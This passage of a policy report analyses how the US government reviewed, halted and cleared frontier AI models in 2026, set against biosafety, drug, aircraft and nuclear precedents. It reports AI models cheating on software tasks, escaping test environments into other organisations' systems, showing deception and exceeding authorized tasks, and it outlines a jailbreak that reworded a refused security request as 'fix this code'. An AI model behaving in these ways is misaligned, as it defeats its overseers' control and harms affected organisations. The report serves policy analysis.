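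OpenAI complied but called the preview a "short-term step" and did not want such a process to become the default. Altman publicly called it "bad news". On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It is unclear what officials learned in those 12 days, and they may have looked only at hacking. Such a review might not consider other problems, such as cheating on software tasks, which the evaluation group METR caught Sol doing more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

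The government handled GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. It acted before the launch, so nobody lost a tool they were already using, and OpenAI knew what officials wanted before promising anything to the public. But a request gives a company even less to contest than an order like the June letter, which at least cited two laws that lawyers could examine.

### What the August framework contains

Around the start of July, the White House was considering publishing its approach to reviewing models within days, according to a *Financial Times* report that the Center for AI Safety summarized. On August 3, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework due under Executive Order 14409 was complete but declined to describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said officials did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because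 it was unclassified.

The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that:

- it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either;
- during a 30-day review before release, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does;
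- various officials take part in the review, rather than a single office;
- officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible.

The storage rules address the Congressional Research Service's warning about attackers.

Testing nearly finished models also makes sense given what happened in June. Officials stopped Fable 5 because of a weakness in its safeguards, and they can test safeguards properly only on a version close to the one customers will use. But testing this late leaves a company little time to fix any problems officials find, and a 30-day wait costs it more when the product is ready to sell.

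Involving several offices could help or hurt. In June the NSA reportedly wanted export controls while Anthropic heard no objections, and a joint review might have revealed that disagreement before the launch. But a joint review would protect a developer only if it ended in one decision that every agency had to respect, and reports on the framework mention no such rule.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Yet these models most need review before release, because nobody can recall them afterward. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. American companies that publish weights could take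 part, however, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

### What remains unpublished

In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026), who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress think tank, wrote that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

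The first question has no public answer partly because the executive order classifies the threshold, which developers learn "as appropriate". There is some reason for secrecy, since a precise hacking threshold could show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA. But companies need to know early whether a model they are building will face a 30-day review. Tech Policy Press accepted that some technical detail should stay classified, but put this question first among five that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

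Only companies that take part get the details of the review framework. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress can't write good law on frontier AI without seeing how the administration already reviews it.

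This complaint is stronger than the one about the P3CO panel's secrecy. The panel kept its deliberations and reasons private, but the health department published the definition and the eight criteria, so a virologist could at least work out which proposals were likely to need review.

The third question, whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners" that get a model early, matters most to Britain. Officials had not publicly settled it, and when Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). UK AISI, which found the most worrying weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. If the American framework discourages developers from sharing unreleased models abroad, the US government may lose some of the best testing of its own companies' models.

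Semafor reported that officials told AI companies in August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. The White House still had not released the framework's text by September 10, according to CBS News, or by October 13, according to Conner. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration was more open about its next agreement, perhaps because that one placed no obligations on the government. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump posted the two-page document online. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

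The companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
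4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The first layer came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

On December 3 the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the companies and agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor. The companies are also to publish a roadmap by then for technical controls on risks such as hacking and biological misuse, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline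 for external auditor" (December 2026). Board reviews are also scheduled for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

The accord covers risks that the June order left out, including biological and chemical ones and the chance that a model itself misbehaves. Its outside auditors could become a useful check if they publish their findings. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, there is no penalty for missing a deadline, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord also has little bearing on what went wrong in June, because although an auditor can tell a board that a safeguard is weak, the accord does not settle when the government may pull a model off the market or what it must show first.

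### Delays the companies chose

Some of the longest delays since June were the companies' own decisions. They are easy to confuse with government action because they happened in the same months and often concerned the same risks.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after release | Commerce Department, by order | 18 days for Fable 5; selected Mythos 5 users waited 14 |
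| Broad launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days until the green light |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's strongest models | OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 |
| Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic | Until its misuse filters improve |

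OpenAI stopped training in September after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). The classified tests under the June order measure hacking ability, so a model with these faults could do well on them.

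Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's two delays on November 30, 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He said no incident had prompted the training delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

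Government pressure may still have influenced Anthropic's second delay. Anthropic had lost its best product for 18 days over one failed filter, which gave it a commercial reason to improve its filters before the next launch. But no public evidence shows that officials asked for the delay, and Anthropic can end it without their permission.

It is harder to tell how the government treated other models released after the summer. Since the framework is private, customers cannot know whether a model that launched on time had a full review, a short one or none. The GPT-5.6 case became public largely because Altman and OpenAI talked about it.

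### Is it a license in all but name?

In an August article published by the Center for American Progress, Conner made the fullest case that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government had forced Fable 5 off the market, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and later allowed its release, and then written secret standards for the next models. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5, and a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic reportedly recorded the company's agreement to collaborate on future releases. Conner accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but worried that secret rules make favoritism easy. For example, before an election, officials could count one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's.

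People on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

The main argument that the system remains voluntary is legal. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service said it stops short of licensing or preclearance. A Just Security article published before the June 12 order argued that real licensing would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without one. Companies can also stay outside the process. Developers of open models are exempt, many firms with weaker systems probably fall below the threshold,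 and no known rule penalizes a company for declining to submit a model.

The prediction about the courts has been the least accurate. The Commerce Department soon stopped a model under an existing export law, and no court ruled on the order. The department's export chief later cited that power as a warning to companies that skip the voluntary process. Companies can still refuse to take part, but they have strong reason not to, and a source told Axios that they participate to stay in the government's "good graces".

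For the handful of American companies with leading closed models, the system works much like a license. They show officials the model, wait, and launch when nobody objects. It lacks the parts of licensing that protect an applicant, such as published criteria, a deadline for an answer and a right of appeal. For everyone else it is voluntary or unavailable. If a company launched a covered model against officials' wishes and kept it on sale, that would be clear evidence that the system is not a license in practice. Anthropic came close to trying this on June 12, when it left Fable 5 online past the government's 90-minute deadline, but the model was offline by that night.

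## Why do governments reverse a clearance?

Companies and laboratories could plan for reversals if they knew what caused them. Officials usually say they have learned something new, but there are at least five possible explanations:

1. Officials learned something new about the risk.
2. The review had tested something other than what later failed.
3. Reviewers had no fixed standard, so the same facts could support either decision.
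4. A different body took over the decision.
5. A shock or a political conflict drew attention to a risk that officials had been tolerating.

These explanations can be tested against four cases: NSABB's change of advice on the bird flu papers in 2012, the 2014 pause, the 2025 halt and the June 2026 order against Fable 5. In 2012 the board moved from restriction towards publication, while the other three cases were halts. The June order overrode a non-objection rather than a clearance. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits the public evidence.

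| | 2012 | 2014 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Review tested something else | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| No fixed standard | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Different body | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Shock or conflict | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |

### Did officials learn something new?

In 2012, the same members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reconsidered the same question and changed their answer after receiving new information. The board stated that this information "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation" (NSABB, 2012). NIH noted that the board had received revised papers and other new data and had heard from influenza specialists.

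Even so, one NSABB member, Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. He complained that the invited experts' laboratories did the same kind of work and stood to gain from the decision, MDedge reported. He did not allege a sinister motive, but saw a bias towards "how to get us out of this difficult situation". NIH's Amy Patterson replied that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he could have, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

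The government launched a new policy for reviewing such research one day before the board announced its vote, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted. The policy may also have made members feel freer to support publication. But the new facts probably mattered most, because even Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full.

The evidence behind the 2014 pause was real but indirect, since the accidents had happened in laboratories doing other work. When officials stopped experiments in 2025, they had learned nothing new about them. The audits that exposed NIH's weak oversight dated from 2023, and the White House had written stricter rules since.

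Amazon's finding was new in June 2026, but the government's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, played down its role in the order. He told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. If officials made that evaluation before June 9, it was not new, and they could have objected before the launch. They had about a day to do it if they started after Amazon's warning.

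An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. On launch day, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model", so by that standard officials already had a reason to stop it on June 9. Something else must explain why they waited until June 12.

### Did the review test the wrong thing?

Before the 2014 pause, reviewers had judged proposals on their scientific merit, and in a few cases on safety. The pause followed failures elsewhere in handling dangerous material, including a forgotten box of smallpox that no grant review would have found.

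Fable 5 fits this explanation less well than it first seems. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic had stressed that nobody had found a universal one. According to Luta Security, Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" and turned the answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Outside testers had already found two narrow jailbreaks before the launch, in an older model with similar filters. The tests had therefore revealed this kind of failure, but nobody had decided in advance whether it was a reason to stop a model.

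Governments may reverse clearances because they lack an agreed standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Anthropic likewise wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

However, having a standard doesn't prevent a reversal. The 2013 framework for bird flu research had seven criteria, and the government paused projects that had probably met all of them. In 2025 the White House replaced a finished policy the day before it was due to take effect. The lack of a standard also can't explain the timing of a halt, because there was no standard before the halt either.

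### Who made the second decision?

In all three halts, one group of officials let the work proceed and a different group stopped it. The White House and the health department paused research that NIH had funded. In 2025 a new president ordered the halt, and NIH's leadership overruled staff who wanted a shorter list of projects. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary acted at the president's direction, although his department's testers had a long-running agreement with Anthropic. The 2012 case is the only one in which a body changed its own advice, and it is also the case with the best evidence.

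Four cases are too few to prove that reversals tend to come from a different body than the one that granted the clearance, but the pattern makes sense. People who have approved something have a reason to defend it, so a necessary halt may have to come from someone else. A new decision-maker may also give more weight to risks that the first reviewers accepted, or not know why they accepted them. A change of body is therefore not a sign of a bad decision, but it does make a clearance less reliable, because the holder has to satisfy people it may never have met.

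### How alarm spreads

Senior officials usually step in after something has frightened them. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained how a fear can outgrow the evidence for it. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people voice alarm, others who know little about the matter take their alarm as evidence and repeat it. Others go along despite doubts, to avoid disapproval. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so the alarm spreads further. Their examples include the scares over buried chemicals at Love Canal and over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples.

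The 2014 pause fits this account fairly well. The accidents were vivid, and critics of gain-of-function research used them to press their case. Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this "availability entrepreneurs", a term that implies no bad faith. They accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing a debate on a neglected problem. The campaign against gain-of-function research led to the first large risk-benefit study of the work.

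A halt prompted by a vivid event is not necessarily an overreaction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, pointed out that judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind can also lead to inaction when none do. Officials may have been too relaxed about laboratory accidents before 2014 and roughly right afterwards.

Kuran and Sunstein were mainly interested in mass pressure on regulators. Public alarm cannot have caused the June order, which came about a day after Amazon's warning, before the public had heard of any flaw. But Kuran and Sunstein also describe *local* cascades within small groups, and a few senior officials taking calls overnight would be such a group. At least five companies besides Amazon called. Officials had six independent reports if each company had tested Fable 5 itself, but fewer if some were repeating what they had heard. Officials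 told Fox Business that all six had found the workaround, but the companies' findings are not public.

Anthropic's defenders may also have had a cascade. The security leaders who signed the open letter with Moussouris had not read Amazon's research. Kuran and Sunstein think it can be rational to follow better-informed people, but after the first informed opinion, further signatures add little evidence about what the research contained.

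Political scientists call a related motive *blame avoidance*. The public punishes officials for a visible disaster more than it rewards them for leaving a useful product alone. This could explain why officials were silent before June 9 and then moved so fast. Officials who merely don't object leave no signed approval. Once Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury secretary, doing nothing became riskier for officials, because investigators of any later attack would find out about that conversation. The losses from a halt fall on customers, who can rarely prove them. But honest concern about security would have produced the same behavior, and no public document shows what the officials' motives were. Osterholm's 2012 complaint is the closest thing to direct testimony about such a motive in any of the four cases.

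### What the cases cannot tell apart

The accidents of 2014 were both new evidence and a shock. The infection rate that Lipsitch used came from CDC data on earlier years, which had not led anyone to stop the research. This suggests that the attention the accidents drew mattered as well as the information they provided. But the accidents also showed that even federal laboratories with good reputations made serious mistakes, which an average rate does not show.

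The reasons for the June 2026 order are even harder to separate. In the weeks before it, the administration had quarrelled with Anthropic over the Mythos partner list, the NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls, and the president had signed a new order on AI review. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in April outsiders had gained access to the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. Any of these events could have made officials more willing to act on Amazon's report.

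GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, yet it stayed on sale, so that behavior cannot have been the whole reason. Hostility to Anthropic was probably not the whole reason either, because OpenAI, which the Pentagon had not labeled a supply-chain risk, had to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Officials most likely feared the hacking ability of the strongest models and trusted Anthropic less, which would explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. The comparison with OpenAI is weaker than it looks, though, because after June 12 officials needed to treat the next strong model similarly to seem fair.

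The way the order ended does not show whether the government halted the models because of the flaw or because it distrusted Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the return of both models restored the situation of two weeks earlier, except that Anthropic had promised closer cooperation. Anthropic had also added a filter. The filter would have resolved a halt over the flaw, and the promises a halt over distrust, but Anthropic delivered both at the same time.

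### Why a clean test does not predict a clean release

A reversal can also follow a sound test, because finding no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose testers attack a model for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If each hour of attack independently has the same small chance *r* of success, the chance of finding nothing is about e^(−1,000*r*). That chance is about 5 percent when *r* is 3 in 1,000 and lower when *r* is higher, so 3 in 1,000 is the 95 percent upper bound on the hourly success rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* hours without a jailbreak the bound is about 3/*n*.

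If the safeguards were 100 times better than that, with a true rate of 3 universal jailbreaks per 100,000 hours, they would pass the original 1,000-hour test 97 percent of the time. But suppose attackers spend 100,000 hours on the model after its release, which is roughly what 50 people working full time could do in a year. They would find three universal jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent.

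More testing helps, but not enough. To be 95 percent confident that 100,000 hours of hostile effort have no more than a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw, testers would need to work almost 6 million hours without finding one. That is about a year's work for 3,000 people.

Real attacks break these assumptions in both directions:

- An hour of a government tester's time should find more than an hour of an outsider's, which makes the calculation too gloomy.
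- Testers who try the same ideas cover less ground than their hours suggest, so the true rate could exceed the bound.
- Attackers copy each other, so their successes cluster. For the same average number of finds, this lowers the chance of at least one, but each find spreads further.
- The rate changes over time, because developers repair filters and attackers automate their methods.

The 1,000 hours behind this example are also imperfect evidence about Fable 5, because the bounty hunters attacked a stand-in for it. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a few days, which suggests that an hour of skilled work counts for far more than an average hour.

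The bounty hunters found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours of hostile use would yield about 200, many of them duplicates. Anthropic's own tests had therefore given everyone reason to expect a finding like Amazon's. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a halt, the government should have objected to Fable 5 before its launch.

### When a halt is worth its cost

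Since some failures are almost certain, officials need a way to decide which ones justify a halt. A simple rule is to suspend when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *s*) > *C*

*p* is the chance that the capability leads to serious harm if it stays available, and *L* is the size of that harm. *s* is the share of the harm that would happen anyway because attackers have other means, so 1 − *s* is the marginal risk as a share of the total. The left side is the harm a suspension would prevent. *C* is the loss from suspending, including the harm to defenders who lose the tool. *p* and *C* must cover the same period.

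The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for Fable 5. They assume a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss, which makes the expected harm $100 million.

| | Other tools do almost as well (*s* = 0.95) | Other tools do much worse (*s* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a halt would prevent | $5 million | $80 million |
| Cost of the halt | $50 million | $50 million |
| Decision | Leave it available | Suspend |

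The two sides can agree on the chance of an attack, the damage and the cost of a halt, and still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about *s*. With these numbers, the break-even point is *s* = 0.5. If *s* is 0.95, the benefit of a halt exceeds its cost only when the chance of harm is above 10 percent.

The June dispute was largely about *s*. In Anthropic's tests of other models, *s* was close to 1 for Amazon's finding, and in an open letter quoted by CyberScoop, security specialists disputed that Fable 5 offered any unique "uplift". Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks argued the bypass was serious and let people operate a cyberweapon, which would imply a low *s*.

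Anthropic and the officials were closer than they sounded. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model, so it would presumably accept a low *s* for Mythos's full abilities. Officials would probably accept a high *s* for routine code review. The two sides disagreed about which of these the bypass had made available. Suppose the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities (*s* = 0.2) with probability *q*, and otherwise only to ordinary bug-finding (*s* = 0.95). If the other illustrative figures stay the same, a halt is worthwhile only when *q* is above 60 percent. Testers could have narrowed the estimate of *q* within days by trying the bypass on harder tasks.

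Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks includes part of this reasoning. Its first criterion, "capability gain", gives a jailbreak a low score when existing tools can do the same thing, so it measures 1 − *s*. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. These mostly affect *p* and *L*. Anthropic drafted the scale after the halt, and its own June case would score low on capability gain, but that isn't a reason to reject the criterion.

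The value of *s* also changes. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If so, each month of a halt would prevent less harm than the one before, while continuing to hinder defenders.

In virus research, *s* is easy to misread. It includes only harm that would have happened without the experiment, for example because the same strain would have evolved in birds. In 2014 Stephen Eubank weighed the risk of a laboratory pandemic against that of natural ones, but a natural pandemic doesn't replace a laboratory one, so it doesn't raise *s*. The formula is also less useful here, because *L* can be millions of lives and a small error in *p* can outweigh every other term.

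### Why stopping and resuming need separate thresholds

Risk estimates change as new reports come in, and a single threshold can turn small changes into repeated reversals. Suppose that over five weeks, officials estimate the harm a halt would prevent at $55 million, $45 million, $60 million, $40 million and $55 million. If they act whenever the estimate crosses $50 million, they suspend the model three times and restore it twice, although the evidence has barely changed. If they suspend it only above $70 million and restore it only below $30 million, it stays on sale throughout. Thermostats use a similar gap between the temperatures at which they turn the heating on and off.

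The gap between the two thresholds is useful because every switch does some harm. Customers whose automated jobs broke on June 12 did not get that work back on July 1. The gap should be wider when estimates are noisier or switches do more harm. Officials who fear a catastrophe can lower both thresholds and keep the gap between them.

The drawback is that when an estimate falls between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the model is already suspended. With an estimate of $50 million, a model on sale would stay on sale, while an identical model under suspension would stay off the market. The developer of the suspended model could fairly complain of unequal treatment. Blame avoidance makes this worse, because officials have more to fear from lifting a halt too early than too late, and may keep lowering the level of risk they will accept before they lift it.

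Officials set no level of risk at which any of the three halts would end. The two research halts were to last until a new policy was in place, and in June 2026 officials gave two different conditions for ending the third. Most of these conditions depended on the government finishing its work, so a tuberculosis study that NIH's reviewers considered safe has to wait as long as a dangerous experiment.

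## How do drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators suspend what they have approved?

Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants often have no fixed risk threshold for lifting a suspension either, but the law sets out in advance who may suspend an approved product, on what grounds, and how the company can respond. All three can suspend first and hold a hearing later. Yet in the best-known drug and aircraft cases, officials had worrying evidence for months before they used that power.

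### The general rule on licenses

Most federal agencies work under a default rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. 558(c). Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, an agency must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct might justify doing so, and give the holder a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The Act defines a license broadly, as almost any form of official permission.

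An agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The safety exception is wide because nearly every emergency involves safety. But it removes only the advance warning, and the agency must still give the holder any hearing its own statute provides.

The rule would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026. The company had no license, and Congress has exempted export controls from this section and most of the rest of the Act.

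### Drugs: phenformin and Tysabri

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to offer a drug's maker a hearing before it withdraws an approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, one ground is that new evidence, "evaluated together with the evidence available" at approval, reveals that the drug has not been shown to be safe. New evidence can include results from test methods that did not exist at approval, so a withdrawal on this ground doesn't imply that the original reviewers made a mistake.

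Because hearings take time, the law lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary then gives the company prompt notice and an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate the decision to suspend.

Nobody used the power until 1977. Doctors were prescribing phenformin to control blood sugar in adult-onset diabetes, but it sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in October 1976 to take the drug off the market. The following April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an emergency suspension. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, but they could have taken another six to twelve months. On July 25 Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin's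 approvals.

The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing between four and 60 patients a month. The suspension order put the likely deaths during the ordinary process at between 10 and 700, although the monthly figures would give about 24 to 720. Califano weighed five questions:

1. How severe is the harm the drug could do before the ordinary process ends?
2. How likely is that harm?
3. What would patients risk by losing the drug at once, given the other treatments available?
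4. Will the drug probably lose its approval anyway?
5. Are there other ways to protect the public?

Answering these questions is much like weighing the harm a halt prevents against the harm it causes. Asking whether the drug would lose its approval anyway also makes an emergency halt less likely to end in another reversal.

Califano's order gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments, and allowed limited distribution to the few for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that an emergency order couldn't rest on old data and that the law did not allow a delayed or partial suspension.

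The plaintiffs lost *Forsham v. Califano*. District Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* held that a hazard can be imminent without a crisis, as long as serious harm is substantially likely during the ordinary process. The FDA could rely on the old data because it had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them. Corcoran also ruled that the secretary could act on phenformin before other drugs that might be equally dangerous. His review was deferential, but he did examine the evidence and the reasoning, which no court did for the June order. The final ban came in 1978, according to The Tan Sheet's *Diabetes Claim Warnings Signal Spread Of Violative Products*.

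In an opinion by Judge Leventhal (1974), a federal appeals court set aside the FDA's withdrawal of approval for pellets of DES, a hormone that farmers gave to livestock. The FDA had neither held a hearing nor made the emergency finding that would have excused one.

Companies can also stop selling a drug voluntarily, and the FDA may ask them to. If a company agrees to give up its approval, the FDA publishes a notice summarizing its own and the company's views of the reasons.

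The FDA approved Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its maker voluntarily withdrew it from the market, after three patients in clinical trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The FDA also halted the trials, but the drug kept its approval. The agency let one trial resume in February 2006, after a re-examination of the earlier trial patients found no more cases. It then consulted its advisory committee, and Tysabri later returned to the market.

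FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) sets out the terms on which sales resumed that June. Only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, then a check after three months, after six months and every six months after that. The drug was for patients whom other treatments had failed, and they could not combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system. Psychiatric Times reported that five of the 12 advisers had opposed letting patients take it as a first treatment.

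When the FDA let Tysabri return to the market, it acknowledged that no one could predict who would get PML and that no treatment existed. But doctors now had a way to catch cases early and count them. More cases appeared after the return, among patients taking Tysabri alone, and the FDA worked with the maker to change the label. The drug stayed on sale, probably because regulators had allowed for further cases when they let it return.

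### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a type of aircraft once and then corrects it through airworthiness directives. It issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A directive can require an inspection, a repair or a new procedure, and nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes comments first, but it can skip both steps in an emergency.

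On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it detected too steep an angle. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to regain control in such a situation. Aerospace America (2019) noted that the directive did not mention MCAS.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had estimated by December 3 that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing never fixed the software, even with the directive in force. The estimated death toll was over 2,900. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the plane keep flying.

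That decision looks less reckless when the same estimate is expressed as a rate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 300 of the aircraft were then in service, though Boeing was delivering about 30 more a month. That fleet would have completed a little over 200 aircraft-years by July, which implies roughly a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix.

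But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in ten would fail, the chance of a crash before July rises to about 20 percent. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to the fault and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. The decision to keep flying depended on a guess about how pilots would react, which the FAA could have tested in simulators within weeks.

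The FAA's later explanations were inconsistent. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the committee that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the crash when it made the estimate. He later said in written answers that by the time of the November directive, the FAA had already decided to require a design change to MCAS. The committee never learned which senior officials had seen the estimate. In February 2019, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS, which would mean that complying with the rules hadn't made the plane safe.

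An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the second crash of that model. The two crashes killed 346 people, FlightGlobal reported. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX, while the FAA still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that suggested similarities between the crashes.

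The route back took 20 months and was much more open than the decision to keep flying had been. In August 2020 the FAA published the proposed changes for public comment, and in November it lifted the grounding and issued a directive with the final conditions:

- New software had to compare both angle sensors and stop MCAS from activating repeatedly.
- The warning that tells pilots the sensors disagree had to work.
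- Airlines had to separate certain wires in the tail controls.
- Pilots got revised emergency procedures and had to train in a simulator.
- Each stored aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers before it returned to service.

Boeing had spent years persuading airlines that MAX pilots needed no simulator training, and reversed its position only in January 2020. The grounding thus led to a safeguard that the original approval had left out.

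In 2022, a committee of the National Academies recommended broad improvements to the FAA's method of estimating risk. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the second crash, complained that the FAA had refused to discuss with the committee the data the agency had used after the first crash, according to The Columbian.

### Nuclear plants: the backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors to run for decades and keeps learning about safety during that time. It calls a new requirement for an approved plant a *backfit*. Its guidelines describe backfits as a normal part of regulation, provided that the agency reviews and justifies each one.

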